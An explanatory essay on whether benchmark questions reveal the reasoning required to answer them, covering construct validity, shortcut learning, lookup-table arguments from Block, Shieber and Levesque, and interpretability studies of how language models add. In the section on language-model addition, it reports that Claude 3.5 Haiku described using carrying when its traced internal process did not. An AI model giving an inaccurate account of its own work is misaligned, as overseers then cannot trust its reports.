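# Whether a benchmark's questions show what reasoning is needed to solve them

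## The inference from a question to the thinking behind its answer

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Many benchmarks are named after a mental ability, such as commonsense reasoning or reading comprehension. People who look through the questions often conclude that a machine could answer them only by using that ability, and some also predict that the benchmark will stay unsolved until machines have it. Whether the wording of the questions can support these conclusions is a measurement problem, which psychologists were studying decades before chatbots were first tested.

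A benchmark score is usually the share of items (questions or tasks) that a system gets right. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) gives an example from tests of sequence continuation, where the item is to continue 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. The answer 21 counts as an error of 0, any other answer counts as an error of 1, and the test score is the average error over all items. The score does not depend on how the test-taker got to 21, so someone who adds the last two numbers scores the same as someone who recognises the Fibonacci sequence and recites it.

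How a program reached its answers hardly mattered for the earliest benchmarks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces benchmarking to the 1960s, when buyers ran benchmark programs to choose a computer. From the mid-1980s, the US defence research agency DARPA sponsored shared tests of speech recognition and machine translation. A program that transcribed speech well was useful however it did so. Raji and colleagues argue that the problem arose later, when researchers began to treat benchmarks as measures of general abilities such as language understanding.

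*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates a modern benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. Its example is GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the correct answer. The score comes only from the metric, so treating it as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning requires an inference that must be justified.

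Authors often make that inference when they describe a test. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), for instance, describes DROP, a set of questions about short passages, as "requiring discrete reasoning", meaning operations such as counting and sorting. (The same paper doubts that some of the well-known benchmarks it lists measure what their names suggest.) In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define reasoning more fully, as a search through intermediate concepts in which both the next step and when to stop depend on what the solver has found so far. They distinguish it from memorisation (near-exact retrieval of text seen before) and from what they call comprehension (learned association). In one of their sample items, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and a solver can pick the option "populated areas" just from the link between "people" and "populated".

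Another item from Nwadike and colleagues asks for the flaw in an argument about early schooling. From reading the item, they conclude that it "cannot be answered through memorization or token-level comprehension alone". They also explain that when test items leak into a model's training text, the test can become one of memorisation. These two statements are consistent only if the first assumes, without saying so, that the solver has not seen the item before. The claim is therefore partly about the item and partly about the solver's history, which can't be learned from reading the item.

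### Four routes to Austin

Consider the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" It comes, slightly reworded, from Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study by researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They remark that the answer intuitively requires two steps, and then ask whether a model really takes them. There are at least four ways to arrive at "Austin":

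- Recall that Dallas is in Texas, then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin.
- Recall a direct association between Dallas and Austin, two names that often occur near each other in print, without any thought of Texas.
- Notice that the question has to do with Texas and guess a well-known Texan city. This uses the first fact and skips the second.
- Remember the question itself, together with its answer.

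Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) notes that a model asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located could output "Austin" without knowing how Dallas, Texas and Austin are related, because it might have seen the question in training.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) calls the starting point of such a question the head entity (here Dallas) and the unstated middle term the bridge entity (Texas). It describes two ways a model can answer without using the bridge entity. The model can link the head entity straight to the answer because the two often appear together, or it can ignore the head entity and give the answer that most often follows that wording. The paper gives the example of a question asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year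 Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could reach the answer, the United States, from the actress's name alone, or because the United States is a common answer to questions about countries.

The Dallas question does not contain the word "Texas", and the scorer never checks for it. Readers think of Texas at once, so they can easily mistake it for part of the question. All four routes fit the wording and produce the same answer, "Austin".

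Solvers who use different methods can all correctly name Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, but their answers differ when the question is about Buffalo instead. A solver who recalls the state and then its capital says Albany, one who guesses a well-known city in the state says New York, and one who has only memorised the Dallas question has no answer. The Dallas question alone cannot distinguish these solvers, and a thousand questions will do so only if the alternative methods fail on many of them.

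The routes open to a solver depend on what it has stored, which can change while the question stays the same. To block the direct association, Yang and colleagues had to look beyond the questions and search about 4.8 billion documents for pages containing both the head entity and the answer. They judged 85% of the queries in one earlier dataset prone to shortcuts. The Dallas question has also become a standard example. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses 100 prompts on the same template, with places including Anchorage, Munich and Mumbai. Models trained on text from after 2025 have therefore had more chances than earlier models to memorise questions of this form. A system with web access has a fifth route, which is to look up information. In *SituatedThinker* (2025), a model is asked a similar question, the capital of the second largest US state by area, and starts by writing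 code to fetch a ranking of the states from a website.

### The requirement claim and the process forecast

People often make two different claims together. The requirement claim is that an item or benchmark can be solved only by a named process, R. For the Dallas question, R would be recalling the state and then its capital. The process forecast is that machines will solve the benchmark only when they have R.

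The requirement claim matters to anyone judging an existing system. If it is true, a high score proves that the system has R, and one can expect R to show up in other work too. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) finds that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities. Freiesleben points out that readers then understand "reasoning" in a model as they would in a person, and infer a whole set of related abilities. A person who can name the capital of the state containing Dallas can surely also say which state Dallas is in, but a system that remembered the sentence might not be able to. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist quoted in Ananya's *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, warns that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the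 ability. The claim also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act calls for risk assessments based on suitable benchmarks, as Bean and colleagues note in a summary of their study.

The process forecast matters for planning. Someone who believes that a test needs R, and that R is decades away, will expect the test to remain unsolved for decades, and any jobs or safeguards that seem to depend on R to last as long. People have made forecasts of this kind about chess and about Winograd schemas, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. If R was never needed, a system without it may solve the test early, and a forecaster who still holds the requirement claim will then wrongly credit the system with R.

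Whether the requirement claim is true does not fully settle whether the forecast is right. If the claim is true, no system will solve the benchmark without R, but predicting a date also requires judging how far away R is, which is a separate and usually harder question. If the claim is false, the forecast may still turn out right by luck, if machines happen to acquire R first and use it to solve the benchmark. For the same reason, the fact that a system with R solved a benchmark does not show that R was necessary.

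Many claims that a question requires a particular process wrongly assume that, because this process would produce the answer, no other process would. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) distinguish these two claims in vision research. One of their case studies found that a visual reasoning task may not require the feedback mechanisms that earlier work had suggested were necessary.

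### Construct validity, shortcuts and competence

A construct is the ability that a test's designers want to measure, and construct validity is the degree to which scores support conclusions about that ability. Specialists agree on little beyond that. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, says there is no definition of validity that everyone accepts. Freiesleben distinguishes three accounts, which require different things of someone who has written a thousand capital-city questions and wants to call them a test of two-step reasoning.

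On the causal account, which the psychologist Denny Borsboom defends, a test of two-step reasoning is valid only if two-step reasoning exists in the systems under test and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. On the inferential account of Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, validity depends on whether there is enough evidence for the particular conclusions that people draw from the scores. The nomological account, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955, is the oldest of the three. It defines a construct by its place in a network of relations. For example, scores for reasoning should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence.

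Freiesleben recommends the nomological account for language models because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute. Borsboom objects to this account because correlations, however large, are never enough. The objection is strong against claims that a test needs R, since several reasoning tests could correlate because they all admit the same shortcut. Such a claim is about what produces the answers, so it has to meet the standard of the causal account.

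Under the 1999 edition of the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, testers who interpret a score based on an assumption about test-takers' mental operations should supply evidence for that assumption (cited in Padilla and Benítez, 2014, *Validity evidence based on response processes*). The standards also include a warning that people may solve items in ways nobody intended. Suggested evidence includes asking test-takers about their strategies and recording their eye movements or response times. Psychologists seldom follow this rule. Padilla and Benítez searched for validation studies of this kind published since 1999 and selected only 63 papers.

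A shortcut is a way of getting right answers that bypasses the process the designers intended. In a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: use the shape, count the white pixels (the moons were smaller), or use the position. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes to other positions, because it had learned position. A person would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures favoured shape over the other two rules.

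Geirhos and colleagues include that failure in their definition of a shortcut as a rule that does well on the standard benchmark but breaks down under changed conditions. This definition is narrower than "bypasses the intended process". A system that had stored the right capital for every town in America would skip the step of identifying the state but still answer correctly for Buffalo and every other town, so it takes a shortcut only in the broad sense. People who disagree about whether a model has "really" solved a benchmark are sometimes using different senses of "shortcut".

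The last distinction is between performance and competence, which cognitive science took from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt it to machines. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets the standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or perform badly despite competence because of panic. Models can also fail for incidental reasons. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could not reply in the format a test required, although the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers suggested that it had the ability being tested.

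Competence also doesn't require a specific human-like process. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general method of addition is competent at addition even if no human adds that way, whereas a model that relies on a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it cannot handle new ones. So a benchmark might be good evidence of competence even if the claim that solving it requires a specific human-like process is false.

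### How benchmark authors support their claims

Bean and colleagues carried out the largest check on this. They searched 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for three of them and 2020 to 2024 for the others. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model removed clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then selected 445 articles that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark and answered the same questions about each. Reasoning was the most common target, at 18.5% of the benchmarks.

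| What the reviewers looked for | Share |
|---|---|
| The article defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of articles |
| The definition is contested | 47.8% of those definitions |
| The article gives evidence that the score reflects the construct | 53.4% of articles |
| The article compares results with similar benchmarks | 35.2% of articles |
| Exact matching is at least part of the scoring | 81.3% of articles |

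Almost half of the articles offer no argument that the score reflects what the benchmark is supposed to measure. For the other 53.4%, the review accepted several kinds of evidence. Its examples are benchmarks that used real-world tasks and authors who argued that their design better captured what users want. Such evidence can support a benchmark's relevance to practice, but it doesn't show how a system reached its answers. Bean and colleagues did not count how many articles tested the solution process, but the share must be below 53.4% and may be far below.

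The figures are somewhat uncertain. A second reviewer recoded 46 of the articles, and agreement between the two reviewers was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, and it ends in 2024.

The reviewers judged the claims in an article consistent with its own definition in 435 cases and inconsistent in only 18. Some authors are very careful about what they claim. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) states that its scores reflect performance and not underlying competence. The overreach seems to come more from loose definitions and from how readers later interpret the results. Bean and colleagues, for example, consider GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school maths questions,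 but they ask for more clarity when people interpret it as a measure of logical reasoning.

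## What "requires" can mean, worked through addition

Anyone who reads GSM8K scores as a measure of logical reasoning assumes that its problems require logical reasoning. The word "requires" can mean at least four things in a claim like this. If T is the task and R is the process, they are:

- The human sense: people use R when they do T.
- The logical sense: no possible system could do T without R.
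- The feasibility sense: no system of a size that anyone could build could do T without R.
- The current-methods sense: no system that today's methods are likely to produce could do T without R.

A claim in the logical sense is the strongest because it implies the same claim in the feasibility sense, which in turn implies it in the current-methods sense. Neither implication holds in reverse. The human sense is separate, because we can't infer from how people do a task how anything else could do it.

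Each sense also needs different evidence. Researchers can support a claim in the human sense by watching people solve problems or asking them how they did it. One coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes a claim in the logical sense. Testing a claim in the feasibility sense means calculating how much storage or time the alternatives to R would take. Testing a claim in the current-methods sense means knowing what training tends to produce, and such a claim can go out of date when the methods change.

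Arguments often establish "requires" in the human sense and then assert it in the current-methods sense. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, a study of how a language model adds, starts by observing that people find multi-digit addition trivial because they have a well-defined method, carrying. From this fact about people, Yan infers that a language model that can add arbitrary numbers correctly is probably doing something "akin to the human algorithm". Yan does mention that a model might find shortcuts, and then examines a model's internals, a check that isn't available to someone who only reads a benchmark's questions.

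Addition is a good case for separating the four senses of "requires" because everyone agrees on the right answers, several procedures are known in full detail, and researchers have examined how several models add.

### Block's lookup table

The best-known counterexample to a requirement claim in the logical sense is about conversation. In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Many people have thought that a machine could reliably pass only if it was intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that would pass without any intelligence. It works like this:

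1. Take every sequence of sentences that someone could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the number of sequences is enormous but finite.
2. A large team of programmers picks out every sequence that reads as a conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.
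3. They record all these conversations on tape.
4. The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
5. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. This continues until the hour is up.

The machine replies sensibly to anything the judge types, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it first. Block compares the machine to a man who may know nothing about chess strategy but plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other.

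An obvious objection is that the machine is too big to exist. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of twenty words, a figure he admits is arbitrary. If an hour's conversation has 100 sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. Block mainly replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about the concept of intelligence. That is fair for his purpose, but it means the machine refutes a requirement claim only in the logical sense.

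The same argument applies to every benchmark. A benchmark has a finite number of items, so a lookup table (a stored list pairing each possible input with its answer) could in principle solve it. No benchmark therefore requires R in the logical sense, unless looking up an answer counts as R. Saying that a benchmark requires R is only worth arguing about if the claim is about feasible systems or the systems that current methods produce.

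Block imagines Martians who converse, write and make films as well as people do, but whose psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He says that refusing to call them intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". He holds that at least one way of producing intelligent behaviour, the lookup table, doesn't count as intelligence, but he doesn't say that any one way is necessary. Evidence that a system isn't using a lookup table therefore rules out only one process, and a great many others may remain.

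Where the table came from also matters. Block's programmers needed intelligence to write the conversations, even though the machine needed none to retrieve them. *On the Claim that a Table-Lookup Program Could Pass the Turing Test*, a 2014 paper on such tables, argues that the example should exclude tables that sentient beings create by acting out responses to every possible input. This matters for language models because people wrote much of the text they learn from. The person who wrote out a sum in that text may have had to carry digits, while a model that later repeats it may only have to recall it.

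### How big a table could be

Block also suggests that his machine might be physically possible. If matter is infinitely divisible somewhere in the universe, a tape the size of a human head could hold any amount of information. The programmers could also save space by using the 850-word Basic English, storing conversations as a branching tree, or adding conversational tricks. He concedes that tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

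The computer scientist Stuart Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, calculated how long a conversation such a machine could keep up. He assumes that the smallest region that can store a bit is a cube about 10^-35 metres across, because storing anything in a smaller region would take enough energy to form a black hole. The part of the universe that can affect any given place has a volume of less than 10^79 cubic metres, so it can store at most 10^184 bits. Shieber rounds this up to 10^200. English carries about one bit of information per character, so the number of conversations to store roughly doubles with every character. A store of 10^200 bits is full after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say.

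The result hardly depends on the physics. Even 10^1200 bits would be enough for only about 4,000 characters, or less than five minutes of talk. Shieber also rejects the idea about divisible matter. Work on quantum gravity implies that a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, whatever the matter inside is made of, and this lowers the total to about 10^120 bits.

In a later paper, *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber accounts for signal travel time. With updated figures, a memorising machine the size of the universe would last 36.6 seconds. But a signal can travel only 36.6 light-seconds in that time, so the machine can't use anything stored further away. A store of that radius would last 27.2 seconds, which shrinks the usable radius again, and the figure settles at 27.1 seconds regardless of the size of the universe. With a more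 realistic store, one mile in radius and holding a terabit per cubic centimetre, the machine would last 5.6 seconds.

These calculations assume the judge can ask about anything. Shieber needs this assumption to generalize from the conversations that take place to all possible conversations. Suppose a system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. If the judge picks 100 of them at random, the system's chance of handling more than three quarters is at most about 1 in 500. If the judge picks 1,000, the chance is at most about 1 in 10^27. A system that passes can therefore almost certainly handle a large share of all possible conversations, and no table could hold that many.

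A table that only has to cover a fixed list of questions grows in proportion to their length. Shieber gives the example of a "cooked demo", in which the questioner keeps to topics that the machine's makers have prepared for, so an outsider can learn nothing about the machine's general ability from the transcript. A published benchmark can have the same weakness. A thousand known questions need a table of only a thousand rows, which would fit on any phone. Arguments from storage can support a claim about what a benchmark requires only if the questions come from a very large set and neither the solver nor its makers could have known which ones would appear.

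### The Summation Room

Shieber's estimates rule out one way of faking a conversation, but they don't show what a system that passes must be doing. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist who later proposed a test made of pronoun puzzles, tried to show this for a much simpler task in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009). He was responding to the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers Chinese messages by following the instructions in a book. Searle concluded that convincing answers don't prove understanding, even if the man memorises the book.

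Levesque replies that it depends on the book. Some books would teach the man Chinese as he memorised them, and others would not. Nobody knows what a book that could handle any Chinese conversation would look like, so Levesque replaces Chinese with addition. In the Summation Room, a person who can't add receives a sheet of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to pass back the total.

Book A is a lookup table with ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on to a depth of twenty. The person uses the first number to find the chapter, the second to find the section, and so on down to the twentieth, where the total is printed. Nobody would call this adding, and Levesque agrees with Searle that memorising Book A would not teach anyone to add. But Book A has 10^200 entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10^100, so each atom would have to store 10^100 numbers.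 A partial copy would be useless, since one with 10^20 entries would have only a 1 in 10^180 chance of covering a random list.

Book B is a pamphlet. It has a table with ten rows and ten columns that gives a two-digit answer for each pair of digits, and four procedures:

- The first looks up a pair of digits in the table.
- The second combines a single digit with a three-digit number. Given 7 and 158, it looks up 7 and 8 to get 15, then 1 and 5 to get 06, then 1 and 0 to get 01. It keeps the last digit of each result and returns 165.
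- The third applies the second procedure to a whole column of twenty digits, one after another, starting from whatever the previous column left over.
- The fourth runs the third on each column from right to left, writes down the last digit of each result and passes the other digits on to the next column.

The instructions never mention addition, and the person may not realise that the marks on the sheet are numbers. Levesque still holds that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add, since this is more or less what schools teach.

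Book C is less familiar. It comes with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. There are 10^20 such pairs, which Levesque considered the limit of what anyone could build in 2009. The person starts from zero and uses the device to add each number on the sheet to the running total. After each addition, the person writes the leading digit of the 11-digit sum on scrap paper and keeps the other ten digits as the new running total. After twenty rounds, the running total is the last ten digits of the answer, and the digits on the scrap paper give the beginning.

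Levesque counts this as adding too, in base 10^10 instead of base 10. He argues from Book D, which works like Book B but handles two columns at a time, using a table of 100 rows and 100 columns, and so performs addition in base 100. In binary, a table with two rows and two columns is enough. So the size of the memorised table can't distinguish adding from looking up.

If the task is to add only two ten-digit numbers, however, the device gives the answer in one step. Levesque says that a person who had memorised all 10^20 answers would still not know how to add, because nothing in this one-step method suggests what to do with a longer list. The same device therefore lets one avoid addition when there are two numbers but is part of addition when there are twenty. Levesque concludes that "size matters". Whether a task requires adding depends not only on whether it asks for a sum but also on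 how many different sums might come up.

### Whether the requirement is too thin

Levesque concludes that nobody could work in the Summation Room without adding, which is a requirement claim in the feasibility sense. He first argues that no table of feasible size could hold the answers, and he is right by a huge margin. He then argues that the only alternative is to take the numbers apart, work on the pieces and combine the results. He says any such procedure counts as addition if it uses no other source of information and works for any list of numbers, or could easily be adapted to do so.

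The second step is less secure. Levesque doesn't prove that taking numbers apart is the only alternative, whereas computer scientists can sometimes prove a formal lower bound on what a problem requires. He also rules out phoning a friend or using a calculator, which is reasonable for his purpose but limits the claim to solvers without tools. And his conclusion depends mostly on his broad definition of addition, since the task will naturally require adding if every feasible way of getting the right totals counts as adding.

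This makes the requirement true but not very informative. People who hear that a task requires addition will probably picture the method they learned at school, but the argument gives them no reason to expect that method. Levesque accepts that a procedure might be "roundabout or clever or even bizarre" and says it would still be addition. He supports this with an example from multiplication. The school method for two n-digit numbers takes about n^2 steps, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. A method that Anatoly Karatsuba and Yuri Ofman published in 1962 takes about n^1.58 steps.

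The school method for 36 × 59 uses four small multiplications: 3 × 5, 3 × 9, 6 × 5 and 6 × 9. Karatsuba's method uses three. It multiplies the tens digits to get 15 and the units digits to get 54. It then adds the digits of each number, giving 9 and 14, and multiplies these sums to get 126. Subtracting 15 and 54 from 126 leaves 57, the sum of 3 × 9 and 6 × 5. The answer is 15 hundreds, 57 tens and 54 units, or 2,124. Few people would recognise this as the method they learned, but it is still multiplication.

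The example shows that words like "multiplication" cover any general method that gets the right products, but it doesn't make the requirement more specific. The requirement is still useful, because a system that reliably adds arbitrary long lists must have some compact method, which can be expected to work on new lists. But it reveals very little about the steps. The problem is worse for the conclusion Levesque ultimately wants, that nobody could fake a long, unrestricted conversation in Chinese. People largely agree on which procedures count as adding but not on which count as understanding, so "the task requires understanding" could end up meaning only that the task is too big for a lookup table.

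### How language models add

With two-digit numbers, even the thin requirement disappears. There are only 10,000 ways to choose two numbers from 0 to 99, and a table of their sums would take up less space than a photograph. A language model could have memorised them all. Nobody can tell from a question like 36 + 59 whether it did, so researchers have had to look inside the model.

A child taught the school method adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5 and carries the 1. The child then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, and the answer is 95.

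Lindsey and colleagues, whose study of the Dallas question appears above, traced how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku got the same answer. They looked for features, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to a recognisable property of the text, and examined how these influence one another. They found two parallel routes. One estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to one for a sum near 92. The other finds the exact last digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to one for a sum ending in 5. The model then combines the two to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

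This works without a carry. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so the rough estimate only needs to be within 5 of the true sum to pick out the right one. An estimate of 92 gives 95, while an estimate of 89 would have given 85. The tracing method captures only part of what happens in a model, so there might be a carry that Lindsey and colleagues didn't see, but the routes they found are enough to produce the answer.

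They also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the school method, and it poorly describes the routes they had traced. They explain that the model learned to describe sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do sums through a separate process. Someone who took the model's reply as evidence would have concluded that the model carries and that 36 + 59 requires carrying.

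The last-digit route is also more general than a memorised answer to one problem. The feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in many other places, including a table of astronomical measurements and a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959 gives that volume's year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the model's prediction changed to 1998. This looks like adding by Levesque's standard, because the model has apparently memorised a table for single digits and uses it as part of a larger calculation, much as Book B does.

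Other models seem to use different methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three smaller ones on all 10,000 two-digit sums. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%. In all three, the internal representation of a number a closely fitted a shape called a generalised helix. It combines a straight line, which increases with a, and a set of circles, each given by

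cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each circle is like a clock face with T positions. On the ten-position clock, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Adding their angles, 216° and 324°, gives 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, or position 5. On the hundred-position clock, the same method gives 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add this way, by turning the representation of one number by the angle of the other.

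To test whether the models use the helix, they ran a sum with a different first number and then replaced the model's internal state for that number with the helix version of the original number. If the helix holds the information the model uses, the output should move towards the original answer, and it did. In GPT-J, the average shift was up to 7.21 with the helix, compared with 8.34 with the original internal state itself and 3.09 with a polynomial curve.

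That is strong evidence about how the model represents numbers, but weaker evidence about how it adds them. Kantamneni and Tegmark could see which parts of GPT-J build the helix for the answer, but not how those parts build it. They suspect that the model uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but could not isolate that step. They add that a model may use other methods alongside the clock method. They also tested only numbers that the models process as a single unit of text, so the results don't show how the same models would handle Levesque's twenty ten-digit numbers.

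A rival view is that language models have no definite algorithm for arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark attribute it to a 2024 paper by Nikankin and colleagues, who describe a "bag of heuristics", a collection of simple rules, each carried out by particular neurons and suited to certain patterns. As evidence for this view, Yan points out that models that were good at ordinary addition did badly when the digits were replaced by unfamiliar symbols, and sometimes gave different answers to A + B and B + A. Unfamiliar symbols would slow down most people too, but someone who has mastered addition shouldn't get a different total when the order of the numbers changes.

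The two views sometimes overlap. The routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be called two heuristics, one for size and one for the last digit. They could also be called an algorithm, because together they give the exact answer whenever the size estimate is close enough.

Yan's own experiments were on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which got 97% of sums with one to six digits right. Yan trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read information from each of the model's 32 layers. By about layer 19, the probes could tell almost perfectly whether a three-digit sum involved a carry in the units, tens or hundreds. Other probes could read the sum itself almost perfectly at about the same layer, and anyone who knows two numbers and their sum can work out where the carries were. The carry information might therefore be a by-product of the answer and not a step towards it. Yan accepts that the results don't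 show the model following a human algorithm.

### Transformers that do carry

Some neural networks do carry, though. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained 46 very small transformers (the type of network that language models use) to add or subtract numbers of 5 to 15 digits. Of these, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million problems. They could not have memorised the answers, because five-digit addition alone has 10^10 problems and each network has only about ten million adjustable numbers. Levesque makes the same kind of feasibility argument about Book A.

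Quirke and colleagues found that these networks use carries, but not in the order that children learn. A transformer writes its answer from left to right, so it has to compute whether a carry will reach the first digit before it writes anything. To do this, the networks sort each pair of digits into one of three groups. A pair that adds up to 10 or more always produces a carry, and a pair that adds up to 8 or less never does. A pair that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one from the right.

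In 545 + 458, the hundreds and the tens each add up to 9, so each produces a carry only if it receives one. The units add up to 13, so they carry 1 to the tens, the tens carry 1 to the hundreds, and the hundreds carry 1 to the thousands. The network can now start its answer with a 1 and go on to write 1003.

All 27 accurate networks that could add carried out the same sub-tasks, in an order the method allows. The components that carried out each sub-task differed between networks. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the 48 components they had identified, out of 152, in one five-digit model, it retained 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 components at random.

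This result depended heavily on the training data. Early versions failed on long chains of carries, so the researchers added more of those problems. An even simpler network in earlier work by Quirke and Barez reached 99% accuracy while handling carries across only one digit. It answered 901 to 555 + 446, where the correct answer is 1001. Long chains of carries are rare in random problems, so a network can get a very high score without a complete method. Whether current methods will produce systems that carry properly therefore depends on the training problems as well as the task.

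### The grain of a description

Whether all these systems "do the same thing" depends on how closely one describes them. In *Vision* (1982), the vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for any system that processes information. The computational level covers what function the system computes, and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents its inputs and outputs and what steps lead from one to the other. The implementation level covers how those steps happen physically. Marr pointed out that a child and a cash register might add with the same algorithm, although one uses neurons and the other wires and transistors.

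Two systems can therefore compute the same function by different procedures. Descriptions of a procedure can also vary in detail, or grain. "Takes the numbers apart and combines the results" is coarse, and "carries from right to left" is finer. The table applies descriptions of increasing detail to the sums that each study examined.

| Description | School method | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-J | Small transformers |
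|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct sum | Yes | Yes | In 80.5% of cases | Yes, almost always |
| Combines separate facts about the numbers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Uses carries | Yes | None found | None found | Yes |
| Works from right to left | Yes | No | No | No |

A requirement claim can be true at one level of detail and false at another. Adding correctly trivially requires computing sums. In the feasibility sense, adding long lists of arbitrary numbers very probably also requires some way of breaking them up. But the claim that addition requires carrying appears to be false even for systems that current methods produce, since Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to add without it. Addition also doesn't require working from right to left, even in small networks that do carry. People who argue about whether a model "really adds" may agree on all of these facts but have different rows of the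 table in mind.

How detailed a description of the reasoning should be depends on what someone wants to conclude. Knowing that a system has some general method may be enough to predict whether it will get new sums right, but to predict its mistakes, one needs to know the procedure it uses. A system that carries incompletely will fail on sums like 555 + 446, where one carry sets off another. A system that combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit is more likely to be wrong by ten, which could happen even in a sum with no carries.

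## What can be proved about a task's demands

Levesque argued that nobody could work in the Summation Room without adding, but he didn't prove that every alternative fails. For some other tasks, researchers have proved what any successful system must have. For example, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent can't reliably achieve a wide range of multi-step goals unless its behaviour encodes an accurate world model, meaning information about how its environment responds to actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that machines could behave intelligently without a world model, because they can keep checking the world itself.

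### The world-model theorem

The theorem applies to a simplified environment with a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in one state, the environment moves to each possible next state with a fixed probability, P. For example, a robot that pushes a sticky door might open it with probability 0.3. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions available, and can get from any state to any other.

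A simple goal is to reach a certain state now, at the next step or eventually. Richens and colleagues build harder goals by putting simple ones in a sequence, and call the length of the sequence its depth, n. They also combine sequences as alternatives. For instance, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is a policy, a rule that gives the next action for any goal and any history of events. Its failure rate, δ, compares it with the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success on every goal of depth up to n is at least 90% of the best achievable chance. Failing at a goal that no agent could achieve therefore doesn't raise δ.

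Under these assumptions, anyone who can query the policy can calculate an estimate of each P, with

|error| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

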